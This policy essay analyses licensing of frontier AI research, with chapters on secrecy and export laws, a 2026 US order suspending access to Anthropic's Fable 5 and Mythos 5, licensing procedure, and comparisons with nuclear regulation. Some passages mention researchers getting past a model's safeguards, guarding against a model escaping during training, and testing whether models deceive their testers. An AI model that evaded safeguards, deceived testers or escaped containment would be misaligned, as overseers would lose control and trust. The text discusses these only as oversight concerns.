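Defenders of sorting can reply that an authority doesn't need to predict everything, because it can rule case by case and revise its rulings as results come in. Article VIII lets researchers ask the division where their work belongs. An authority could also replace some predictions with measurements. NIH's grant for the Wuhan work required the scientists to report immediately if an altered virus grew ten times as well as the original. A licence for controlled AI research could require Tarn to stop and report if a new method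 matched an old one with half the compute. Such a condition works only if the recipient complies with it. NIH said the organisation holding the grant had not reported the result promptly, which the organisation disputed.

Case-by-case rulings would also take a lot of work. If each of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at leading AI companies asked about one doubtful idea a month, the division would receive 60,000 requests a year. If each official could decide 100 requests a year, the division would need 600 officials. AI agents could generate far more requests.

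Uncertainty is more serious because Scher thinks the penalties could plausibly include prison, and it would be unjust to imprison someone for a discovery she could not have foreseen. A fairer law would punish researchers who ignored a ruling, hid a result or carried on after they should have stopped. That would make the controlled category workable even when nobody could predict the outcome. But it would not have stopped the transformer from spreading, because its inventors had no obvious reason to ask for a ruling, and anyone could have read the paper by the time an official understood what they had found.

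## Making AI research secret, and controlling who may share it

Once a method is public, banning further work on it does little to stop people from using it. A state that wanted to contain a discovery like the transformer would have to control the information before it was published. The state could classify it as secret, or use export rules to restrict sharing it with foreigners. The United States has laws of both kinds. Congress didn't write any of them for AI, but officials used one against an AI company in June 2026.

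### Four American laws

The strictest such law is the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which covers what it calls Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* defines this as all information on making or using atomic weapons, producing special nuclear material (such as plutonium), or using that material to generate energy, except what officials have declassified. Lawyers call Restricted Data "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, whereas most government secrets become secret when an official marks them. The government interprets the Act as barring a physicist from publishing a warhead design even if she worked it out at home without government money.

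A similar law for AI might make all data on training general-purpose models secret until officials released it. When Congress first adopted this rule for nuclear data in 1946, the government and its contractors held nearly all American knowledge of the bomb. Knowledge of how to train AI is already in textbooks, companies and universities around the world, so a law that broad would outlaw material that technical libraries already hold.

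Making AI research secret would also hinder a treaty. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, representatives of every party would have to see restricted research to classify it. The Atomic Energy Act, in the text on govinfo, lets the President share some Restricted Data with countries that contribute materially to mutual defence. China would be very unlikely to qualify, so an AI secrecy law would need a wider exception.

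The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to one invention at a time. If the head of a government agency believes that publishing a patent application would harm national security, the patent office must issue a secrecy order, according to the USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025). The office then withholds the patent, and the inventor may not disclose the invention. An order lasts a year, but the agency can keep renewing it.

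The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* counts 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of the 2024 fiscal year. The patent office imposed 356 new orders that year, nearly three times as many as the year before, and rescinded 40. A patent video, *Your patent sucks*, gives a later total of 6,543 but is a weaker source. Private inventors with no government backing received only 76 of the 674 orders imposed in the five years to 2024. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, objects that these inventors have no notice that their work may pose a threat.

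Orders can also come too late. In January 1987 the patent office, at the US Army's request, imposed one on three Israeli researchers who had found a way for people to prove their identity without revealing a password. They had already lectured on the method in several countries, and the government soon withdrew the order. The Act is also easy to avoid. Tarn would probably keep a valuable training method as a trade secret instead of patenting it.

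The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) require a licence to export listed weapons, or to share technical data about them with foreigners, even inside the United States. In 2008 a jury convicted J. Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, partly for letting a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student work with data from an Air Force drone project. He received a four-year sentence. A general training method is not on the weapons list, though a model built to guide a missile might be. Just Security notes that regulators designed the rules for single transfers between known parties, whereas today's frontier models can probably generate controlled weapons data themselves.

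The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover civilian technology with military uses. Under their deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Permanent residents are exempt. Even an informal conversation can count as a release. The need for a licence depends on the technology and the country, so a chip company might be free to explain a process to a Canadian engineer on its staff but need a licence to explain it to a Chinese one.

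Model weights were briefly on the EAR's control list. According to JD Supra, a January 2025 rule covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, but not those of open models. The Trump administration declined to enforce it. A new rule, effective 19 November 2026, formally removes the control, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

If Tarn were an American company, the four laws would apply to its work roughly as follows.

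| Law | A paper on a training method | Model weights | A conversation about the method | A foreign colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act | Free unless it contains nuclear data | Probably free, unless the model can reproduce nuclear secrets | As for the paper | May not receive nuclear data without special authority |
| Invention Secrecy Act | Forbidden if it discloses an invention under an order | Forbidden if they disclose such an invention | As for the paper | Same rule as for an American |
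| ITAR | Free unless it contains data on a listed weapon | Free unless the model is built for a listed weapon | Needs a licence if it gives a foreigner weapons data | Needs a licence to receive weapons data |
| EAR | Free if published or meant for publication | Not on the list after November 2026, though Commerce can demand a licence by letter | Counts as an export if it gives a foreigner controlled technology | May need a licence, depending on the technology and country |

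### The exemption for fundamental research

Most American scientists can ignore the export rules because of an exemption for fundamental research. In 1985 President Reagan directed that research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share should stay unrestricted as far as possible. If national security required control, the government was to classify the work. The EAR now exempt technology from such research if the researchers intend to publish it and have not accepted limits on publication for commercial or security reasons. Companies can use this exemption, but ITAR's version covers only research at American universities. Neither version covers controlled technology brought into a project from outside.

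The exemption for published information would undermine a treaty meant to keep AI discoveries from spreading. If the Commerce Department added training methods to its control list but left the exemption alone, Tarn would need a licence to explain its secret shortcut to one Chinese employee, but could post it online for everyone in China to read without one. To prevent this, the government would have to narrow the exemption and require licences for publication.

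### China's controls on technology exports

Chinese law already sorts technology exports into free, restricted and prohibited, much as Scher and colleagues would sort research. The government publishes a catalogue of the restricted and prohibited technologies. To export a restricted technology, a company applies to the commerce authorities, who consider both the trade and the technology. If they approve, they issue a letter of intent, and the company may begin substantive negotiations with the foreign buyer. The company then submits the signed contract, which takes effect only when the authorities issue the licence.

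In August 2020, while the United States was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added technology for personalised recommendations to its list of restricted exports. ByteDance then needed Beijing's permission to sell TikTok's algorithm.

The catalogue covers transfers abroad through trade, investment and cooperation. A separate Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, also applies when Chinese citizens or organisations provide controlled items, including technical data, to foreigners, much like the American deemed-export rule. Like the American rules, these controls have mostly affected business deals and done little to restrict open publication. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have still published model weights for anyone to download.

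### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 the American government used the Atomic Energy Act to stop a magazine article. Howard Morland, a freelance writer without a security clearance, had pieced together the principle of the hydrogen bomb from public documents, interviews and tours of weapons plants. *The Progressive*, a political monthly, wanted to publish his account as an argument against nuclear secrecy. The Energy Department said parts of the draft were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The editors refused, and the government sued.

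American courts hardly ever block a publication in advance, which lawyers call prior restraint. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to do so for the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In *United States v. The Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren found that case different because the papers were historical and no statute had authorised an injunction. He accepted that Morland's article was not a manual for building a bomb, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He weighed the damage to free speech if he wrongly silenced the magazine against the risk of contributing to a nuclear war if he wrongly allowed publication, and in March he issued a preliminary injunction.

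The magazine appealed. A researcher helping the defence found a report with similar information on the open shelves of the library at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, where officials had declassified it by mistake. On 16 September, a small newspaper in Wisconsin printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that revealed much of what Morland had written. The government dropped the case the next day. The appeal court therefore never decided whether the state can make a private person's own ideas secret, and *The Progressive* published the article in November.

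### Encryption as a weapon

Until the end of 1996, the United States controlled strong encryption software as a weapon under ITAR. In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he could publish an encryption method called Snuffle. He had written a paper and source code, the form of a program that people can read. The department told him he needed an arms-export licence. He sued in 1995, and the department then conceded that he could publish the paper without a licence but continued to control the code.

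Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in 1996 that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The government then moved encryption to the Commerce Department's rules, but Bernstein won again before Patel and, in May 1999, by two votes to one in a federal appeals court. The majority objected that officials could refuse a licence on almost any ground, that appeals had no firm deadline, and that no court reviewed the decisions.

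The court later withdrew its ruling so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but in January 2000 Commerce relaxed its rules and let people post encryption source code online if they notified the government. The rehearing never took place, and Patel dismissed what remained of the case in 2003.

In a related dispute, officials let Philip Karn, an engineer, export a book that contained encryption code but not a disk with the same code. Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to post code for his course, won a ruling from another appeals court in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, but the court did not decide whether the export rules were valid. EFF, the digital-rights group that backed Bernstein, credits the litigation with helping to establish that "code is speech". That is fair, but these cases left no appeals court ruling in force on when the government may require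 a licence to publish code.

### Publishing AI methods

An American licensing law would be easier to defend in court if it controlled experiments but not papers. Congress can require a licence for a large training run, much as it does for a reactor. If it forbade Tarn's researcher to describe her shortcut, a court would probably treat the rule as prior restraint. A treaty would not change this, because treaties cannot override constitutional rights, according to the Supreme Court's lead opinion in *Reid v. Covert* (1957).

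A judge might find less speech in model weights than in source code, because nobody can read weights as programmers read code. If so, the state could restrict weights more easily than papers. But papers spread the algorithmic progress that makes compute thresholds obsolete.

A licence could instead require researchers to promise to submit papers to officials before publication. In 1980 the Supreme Court enforced a similar promise against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer. But Snepp had chosen to work for the CIA, whereas a private researcher under a licensing law would have no legal way to continue her work without making the promise. A review system would have a better chance in court if it met the objections in Bernstein's case by including narrow grounds for refusal, a short deadline and an appeal to a judge.

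Even a lawful order might achieve little. The injunction against *The Progressive* bound the magazine but not Hansen, and both he and Morland worked from public sources. Many more people know how to train AI models, and some publish open models from countries outside the jurisdiction of American courts.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The June 2026 order against Anthropic tested export controls on access to AI models. On 9 June Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for cyber defence. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the company. His letter required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report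 republished in News Times (2026).

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order also covered the company's foreign employees. Anthropic had to shut out American users too, because it could not check nationality in real time. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported the shutdown within hours.

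The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the method could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the flaw minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including some from other companies, found the same software vulnerabilities in its tests, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result.

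Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it now needs a licence. Commerce had often sent such letters to chip exporters, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds for the letter, a power in the Export Control Reform Act to set interim controls on emerging technology and an EAR rule on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, such as China and Russia. The letter, however, applied to foreigners from every country.

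The weakest part of the government's case was its claim that using a model amounts to exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a deemed export requires a release of technology, and a user who types a question never sees the weights or the source code. Commerce had also long treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR. Commerce could reply that access lets foreign companies copy a model by distillation, but the deemed-export rule does not cover finished programs, even though people can laboriously reconstruct source code from them. Giving Anthropic employees access to the weights themselves, however, probably is a release.

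On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives asked Lutnick for his evidence and criteria in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). Five days later Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. On 26 June Lutnick exempted listed organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could also use the model again.

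The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time. In July Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce under secretary, told a House committee that no other agency had formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require such a review (S&P Global, 2026).

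Officials also applied pressure without a formal order when they asked OpenAI to restrict its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI complied for a time, although the request was not based on any published standard.

### What secrecy would cost, and how to limit it

The order showed how quickly a rule based on nationality can shut out people who work on safety. Rozenshtein warned that controlling the weights might bar some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw that worried the government, and would drive away foreign talent in the long run. The exemption for foreign staff came two weeks later. A licensing law could require vetting of individuals from the start and exempt those already employed, but checking someone's record abroad takes time and may depend on a rival government's help.

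Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. In 1993 the American government introduced the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls with a secret algorithm and let officials with a warrant decrypt them. The next year Matt Blaze, an AT&T researcher and one of the few outsiders with access to the technology, showed that users could bypass the part that gave officials access. In the Fable dispute, outside experts similarly could not check the government's evidence when the order took effect. If Commerce had published a technical summary, they could have tested whether other models did the same thing.

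Safety researchers at different companies and universities rely on one another's papers, and many need access to model weights. If Tarn found that a common training method made models deceptive but was not allowed to name the method, other developers might go on using it. CEPA argues that the June order hurt the cyber defenders it was supposed to help.

Supporters of secrecy can reply that some delay to safety research is acceptable if dangerous capabilities are delayed more. They can also limit what they withhold. Tarn could publish a warning about the deceptive models without full instructions for making them, and cleared researchers elsewhere could read the rest. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) faults the United States for having no standard way to evaluate such risks and no proportionate remedies, which leaves it with emergency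 controls.

Accidental discoveries need a separate procedure. The secure reporting channel in the draft by Scher and colleagues would help Tarn's researcher only if she could use it without confessing to a crime. Software companies already run similar channels. After the June dispute, Anthropic opened one for people who find ways past Fable 5's safeguards. People who report a flaw often wait for the company to fix it before publishing.

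Unlike a security flaw, a cheaper way to train AI cannot be repaired by a company, and it stays useful for years. The authority would therefore have no natural date for letting the researcher publish, and she would have good reason not to report her discovery unless the authority offered her something in return. It could offer immunity for the discovery itself, a quick ruling, and a dated record so that she could claim credit later. It could also review each secret every year, as American agencies must do for secrecy orders on patents, though in 2024 those agencies lifted only 40 of more than 6,000 orders.

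## How a national authority would grant, supervise and withdraw licences

A national authority would spend most of its time on routine applications to train and release models, and less on secret discoveries. The treaty drafts leave much of the procedure for handling these applications to each state, so the steps below come mainly from American proposals for national law. No legislature has passed any of these proposals.

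The most detailed proposal is the *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), a model bill that the Center for AI Policy, a campaign group, wrote for legislators to borrow. It would set up a new federal agency with powers over permits, hardware monitoring and emergencies. *RTFB*, by the blogger thezvi, goes through the bill section by section. The bill has four permits, for hardware, training, possessing model weights and deployment. LawAI describes a similar scheme without a separate permit for possessing weights.

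An American authority would need a new statute before it could issue any of these permits. LawAI concluded that existing powers would not be enough for a full licensing system. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) reaches the same conclusion, because the Supreme Court now expects Congress to clearly authorise any rule of great economic or political importance.

### What Tarn files

Under the 2024 bill, permits are compulsory for "high-concern" systems, which are at or near the frontier or have a capability that could pose a major security risk. Suppose Tarn expects its model to be one. The data centre needs a hardware permit, for which it must show that it checks its customers' identities and guards against hackers and thieves. Tarn needs a training permit, and the agency would judge its application on:

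- the most capable model it intends to produce, and why that model would be safe;
- a theory that predicts how the model's capabilities will develop;
- what Tarn will do if the model departs from the prediction, including whether it will halt training;
- a maximum compute budget and a timetable;
- protection against intruders, and against the model escaping during training;
- who will receive which information, inside the company and in government, and when.

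A developer's prediction may well turn out wrong, but the authority can still use it to enforce the plan the developer filed. If Tarn forecasts that its finished model will solve 40 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, and the model solves 60 per cent halfway through training, Tarn has to follow its plan.

Developers of specialised systems, such as those for weather forecasting or fraud detection, could use a form shorter than two pages. Thezvi likes the idea but would decide who qualifies mainly by what a system can do rather than what its developer says it is for.

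### Who decides, and by what standard

A panel of three officials, drawn at random and advised by private technical evaluators, would rule on Tarn's application within 60 days. They would score it against published criteria, which the agency would have to update at least once a year. The criteria would include the applicant's reputation and ability to carry out its plans.

Thezvi worries about this discretion. Tarn could spend heavily on preparation without knowing what score it needed, and officials could refuse a company the government disliked. But he also thinks a determined company could usually get round fixed technical rules. The authority could combine the two approaches by setting firm minimum requirements for security and reporting, which applicants can check they meet, and using judgement on the rest.

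The Center for AI Policy's later bill, described in its *Model Legislation* (2025), bases permits on independent private audits. The authority would need fewer testers of its own, but its decisions would depend on the quality of the auditors' work.

American agencies can't normally change their criteria quickly. Mark and Scher set out the usual steps for a significant rule: up to 90 days for a White House office to review the draft, 30 to 60 days for public comment, and up to 90 days for a second review. These steps can take up to eight months, not counting the time to write the rule or answer the comments. If methods became three times as efficient each year, the compute needed for a given capability would halve in that time. An agency also needs a separate clearance to ask ten or more companies the same questions. Mark and Scher say this can take up to 208 days, though the steps they list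 add up to 268. They want Congress to exempt an AI authority from these procedures.

### Conditions and inspections

If the panel approves Tarn's application, it can attach conditions. The 2024 bill mentions outside audits, attempts to break into Tarn's systems to test their security, limits on compute, and compulsory insurance. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that a development licence could require protection against theft, a register of safety incidents, and a risk assessment before each new training run.

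Belfield points to a security scale from the research organisation RAND that runs from SL1 to SL5. A company at SL3 can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but in 2024 no AI company had reached that level. Belfield expects companies to need help from their country's intelligence services to reach SL4 and SL5, which concern attacks by states. A licence that required SL5 at once would in practice be a ban, so the authority would probably have to raise the requirement in stages.

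Staff vetting could follow the American rules on dangerous pathogens and cover everyone who can copy a model's weights. For Tarn that might be a few dozen engineers, far fewer than its whole staff.

The duty to report incidents needs a careful definition. The EU's AI Act already imposes such a duty, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds its scope unclear. OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a public library of software, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. A licence could avoid some of this uncertainty by listing events that Tarn must always report, such as a model gaining access to a computer outside the test environment.

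During training, inspectors would check both the computers and the model. Belfield suggests that the largest data centres should send auditors anonymised reports on how customers use their chips. An auditor could also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use but not what it was computing, which would protect Tarn's secrets. Inspectors could later visit to check that nobody had tampered with the chips.

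Tarn would save copies of the model during training, as developers often do anyway, and test them for dangerous capabilities. Anderljung and colleagues also propose testing whether the model reliably does what its developer intends and whether it can deceive its testers. They want outside experts to have enough access, money and time to test properly, because a shallow test can create false confidence.

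The 2024 bill applies a simpler version to models one tier down, which need no permit. Their developers register a training plan, test the model every month and stop if it scores 80 per cent on any specified benchmark. The model is then classed as high-concern, and the developer needs permits.

### Release, changes and refusals

Finishing the run would not entitle Tarn to release the model. For that it needs the deployment permit, and Anderljung and colleagues describe what the decision might look like:

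| What the tests find | What Tarn may do |
|---|---|
| Severe risk is extremely unlikely | Release the model without extra limits |
| No severe risk found, but much uncertainty | Release it, keep the weights from high-risk parties and watch for new dangers, perhaps for 12 months |
| Some uses are dangerous and others safe | Release it with safeguards, such as identity checks on customers |
| Severe risk that safeguards cannot reliably reduce | Keep it secure and unreleased, and consider deleting it |

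If a model fell short in testing, Belfield would let regulators ask for more tests, better safeguards or further training instead of rejecting it outright. Approval to publish a model's weights would be much harder to get. Thezvi counts eight considerations for deployment in the 2024 bill and argues that a model with open weights would fail five of them, because its developer cannot trace its use, prevent later changes or shut it down.

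Under that bill, each permit covers one model or one set of hardware. Tarn would have to apply again if it substantially changed the model or its users, or added features that it had not described. The bill does not define "feature". Thezvi asked Google's Gemini to interpret the clause. Gemini guessed that a new button for clearing the chat history might need a permit but that making the model faster would not, although thezvi points out that speed matters more to safety.

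Suspending a licence is easier during an emergency. The 2024 bill lets the president declare an AI emergency for up to a year, suspend permits and seize model weights. Outside emergencies, the *Administrative Procedure Act* generally requires an American agency to warn a licence holder in writing and give it a chance to comply before starting proceedings to withdraw the licence. The agency can skip these steps if the holder broke the rules wilfully or public safety demands it. Mark and Scher advise regulators to specify what a licence entitles a developer to and when that entitlement begins, because the constitutional right to a fair procedure depends on these terms.

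An AI licence should also specify in advance who holds the model's weights during a suspension and when the developer must delete them. An airline that loses its licence has to ground its aircraft, and anyone can see whether it has, but an AI developer could stop training the same day and still have a working model on its servers.

If the panel turned Tarn down, it could go to an appeal board, which may consider the case from the start, and then to the courts. Thezvi thinks this protects against the wrong mistake. Criminal trials give the accused several chances because the worst outcome is convicting an innocent person, whereas here it is approving a dangerous model. One of his readers liked that the bill gives a second official in the agency legal standing to challenge its head for being too lenient, which addresses part of the problem without taking away Tarn's appeal.

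The penalties are less well designed. Anyone who trains a model after being refused a permit risks 10 to 25 years in prison, but someone who trains one without ever applying commits only a misdemeanour, punishable by six months to a year. A developer that expected a refusal would be better off not applying.

Still, Tarn would have more protection under this bill than Anthropic had in June 2026, when the government restricted the company's models by letter. LawAI criticises that order for giving Anthropic no due process.

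### The nuclear regulator as a comparison

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already does most of what an AI authority would have to do. A company can apply for separate permission to build and to run a reactor, or for one combined licence. Southern Nuclear applied for a combined licence for two reactors at its Vogtle plant in Georgia in March 2008 and received it in February 2012. The NRC then had to confirm that each reactor had met the acceptance criteria in the licence before Southern Nuclear could load fuel. The first reactor began commercial operation in July 2023.

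If methods improved threefold a year, the compute needed for Tarn's model would fall 81-fold during a four-year review. The NRC has become faster. In December 2025 its staff finished the safety review for a TerraPower reactor in Wyoming, about 21 months after the application. In May 2025 President Trump had ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months. Even 18 months is a long time for an AI model, and the 60 days in the model bill would be quick by nuclear standards.

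In January 2022 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) refused an application from Oklo, a start-up, because the company had not supplied enough information about possible accidents and safety systems, but it left Oklo free to apply again. An AI authority could refuse applications on the same ground, because officials would need to judge only whether the file was complete, not whether the technology was safe.

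Applicants pay for the time NRC staff spend on their case. The rate was a little over $300 an hour in 2025, though developers of advanced reactors have since paid less than half of that. Licensees also pay an annual fee of more than $5 million for each operating reactor. These fees cover most of the NRC's budget.

The NRC usually keeps at least two resident inspectors at each operating plant. They are federal employees who have an office on the site and can go anywhere in it. The NRC moves them after seven years at most so that they don't grow too close to the company. An AI authority could copy this cheaply, since two inspectors at each of the five to ten frontier AI companies in the United States would total 10 to 20 people.

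Nuclear rules also have a better test than the 2024 bill for deciding which changes need approval. A plant may alter its equipment without prior approval unless the change would, for example, raise the likelihood of an accident more than minimally. Under a similar rule, Tarn could add its chat button without applying but would have to apply before it trained the model to refuse fewer requests.

The comparison has limits, mainly because an AI authority would know far less about its subject than the NRC does. Engineers have decades of data on how pumps and pipes fail, but nobody has comparable records for frontier models.

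### How close existing laws come

Several AI laws resemble licensing, but none of those below makes a developer wait for permission to train.

| Law | What the developer must do | May training start without permission? | May release start without permission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notify the European Commission, then assess and reduce risks | Yes | Yes, though the Commission can restrict or withdraw the model later |
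| China's generative AI rules | Pass a security assessment and file with the regulator before offering many public services | Yes | In practice no, for those services |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Register, publish safety plans and report incidents | Yes, because registering is not a request for approval | Yes |
| Illinois law, with audits from 2028 | Publish safety plans and hire an independent auditor every year | Yes | Yes |
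| California's SB 53 | Publish safety plans and report incidents | Yes | Yes |

In the EU, Tarn would have two weeks to notify the Commission once it knew that its model would cross the threshold. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, order its withdrawal from the market and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers resemble those of a licensing authority after it has granted a licence, but the Commission cannot make Tarn wait for approval before carrying on.

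China comes closest to a true licence. Its 2023 rules require a security assessment and a filing for public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. Officially the process is only a filing, but regulators test the model and can delay its launch. A national standard sets pass marks for the developer's own tests, and a model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a list of questions it should not answer. The assessment mostly covers political and other unlawful content. It does not apply to models that a company develops but does not offer to the public, so Tarn could train a model in China for its own use without this permission.

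American state laws rely on disclosure. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that they are converging on requiring developers to publish and carry out safety frameworks, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* calls California's approach "structured transparency". The California legislature dropped a plan for annual outside audits from SB 53 before passing it in 2025. The New York bill text published by the State Senate presents reporting as a way for the government to notice dangerous capabilities when they emerge.

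Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that Congress had still passed no comprehensive law by early December 2026. The leading House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would license auditors instead of developers. Each very large developer would have to retain a licensed auditor with access to unredacted records at any time, according to a summary by the office of Rep. Trahan (2026), who is one of the bill's sponsors. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, who could consider an emergency order. Tarn could therefore train and release its model without a licence unless somebody stopped it. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the sponsors are rewriting the bill so that stricter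 state laws would survive. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says it is not yet clear what their AI legislation will look like.

American officials may be exercising some of the power of a licensing authority without a licensing law. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, claims that the Trump administration regularly blocks frontier model releases on unspecified criteria. The restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026 partly support this claim, but two episodes in one month do not establish a regular practice. If the group is right, developers already need approval, which is the main burden of a licence, but have no application form, deadline or appeal.

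### Finding experts and keeping them independent

Critics can fairly object that the people who best understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. Anderljung and colleagues warn that an authority without enough experts has to rely on what the companies tell it, and may therefore come to serve the industry it regulates (regulatory capture).

Capture can happen even at an agency with plenty of experts. In late 2001, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) suspected that parts of the reactor lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio were cracking, and drafted an order to shut the plant down by the end of the year. The owner asked for more time, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. In March, workers found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the lid, leaving a lining about a centimetre thick to hold in the cooling water. The NRC's inspector general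 concluded that the agency had delayed the shutdown largely to spare the company expense.

The 2024 bill includes strict rules for senior officials to prevent this. They may not own AI shares, have worked at a frontier laboratory in the previous three years, or lobby for three years after leaving. Thezvi worries that this is too harsh. It would exclude many of the people most able to tell whether Tarn's tests were any good. A narrower rule could let former employees join but keep them away from their old company's applications. Anderljung and colleagues also suggest rotating staff between roles and giving many interest groups a say in the rules.

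The authority would have to pay well, too. The bill would let the agency pay 150 per cent of normal federal salaries in many posts. LawAI points to the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that has let agencies hire experts outside the usual civil service rules and pay them more. Neither measure is likely to raise salaries to what frontier companies pay, so the authority would probably always depend partly on outside evaluators.

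Private auditors have a conflict of interest if the developer chooses and pays them, because an auditor who failed Tarn's model might lose Tarn as a client. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this by having the government license auditors, who could then lose their licences. The authority could go further by choosing each auditor and charging Tarn for the audit. The NRC works roughly this way, in that nuclear plants' fees help pay for its inspectors but no plant can choose or dismiss one.

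Companies also try to influence the rules. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have published proposals for US federal legislation. OpenAI published its proposal in June 2026, when US policymakers were looking for a federal approach (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). It would strengthen the government's existing AI testing centre and override state laws. A rule can be good even if a company supports it, but legislators need advisers who can tell which parts of a proposal serve the public.

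Governments can put pressure on regulators. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the five commissioners of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, who said he had been given no cause. Fixed terms and published reasons for decisions would make such pressure harder to hide but would not prevent it.

### The cost to small companies

Some licensing costs are the same for small companies as for large ones. Tarn needs lawyers, security staff and testers whether it trains one model or ten, and a much larger company can spread those costs over more revenue. Anderljung and colleagues accept that regulation can strengthen companies that are already large.

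Belfield replies that compliance would cost a small fraction of what development costs, since only a few companies can afford frontier runs and each does one or two a year. That is convincing for the largest runs but less so for Tarn's. If a review takes 10,000 hours of official time at $300 an hour, the fee would be $3 million, which adds 0.3 per cent to the cost of a $1 billion training run. Tarn's run would cost about $17 million if it rented H100 chips for $2 an hour and got 40 per cent of their rated speed, so the same fee would add about 18 per cent.

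Delay could cost more than the fee. With 8,000 chips, Tarn would finish training in about six weeks. If it rented the chips and then waited 60 days for its permit, the idle chips would cost $23 million, more than the training run itself. A large company could use the chips for other work while it waited. To avoid this expense, Tarn would have to apply before signing the rental contract and trust the authority to meet its deadline.

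Several proposals would help small developers. The 2024 bill includes support for small businesses and exempts research, fast-track and open-source applications from fees. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies. The FRONTIER Act would vary its requirements with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But a small company can still have a dangerous model, so the authority should relax the fees and paperwork for Tarn before it relaxes the tests. It could charge applicants in proportion to their training compute and use fees from the largest runs to pay for reviewing the smaller ones.

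## Work spread across countries, and how states would check each other

A national authority can inspect and punish only within its own country, but an AI project can span several. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* mentions a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. It is unclear which state should license such a project, or which one has broken the treaty if none does.

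### One project in three countries

Suppose Tarn has its head office in country A. One of its researchers works from home in country B and runs experiments on chips in country C.

| State | What happens there | What it could license | How it could stop unlicensed work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Tarn plans, funds and supervises the project | The company and the project | Fine Tarn or block its payments |
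| B | The researcher designs and starts the experiments | Her work on controlled research | Prosecute her |
| C | The chips run the experiments | The data centre and any large training run | Order the data centre to cut Tarn off |

Country C has the most control over the work because chips are physical objects that someone can switch off. Country B has the least, since its officials could observe only a woman typing at a laptop.

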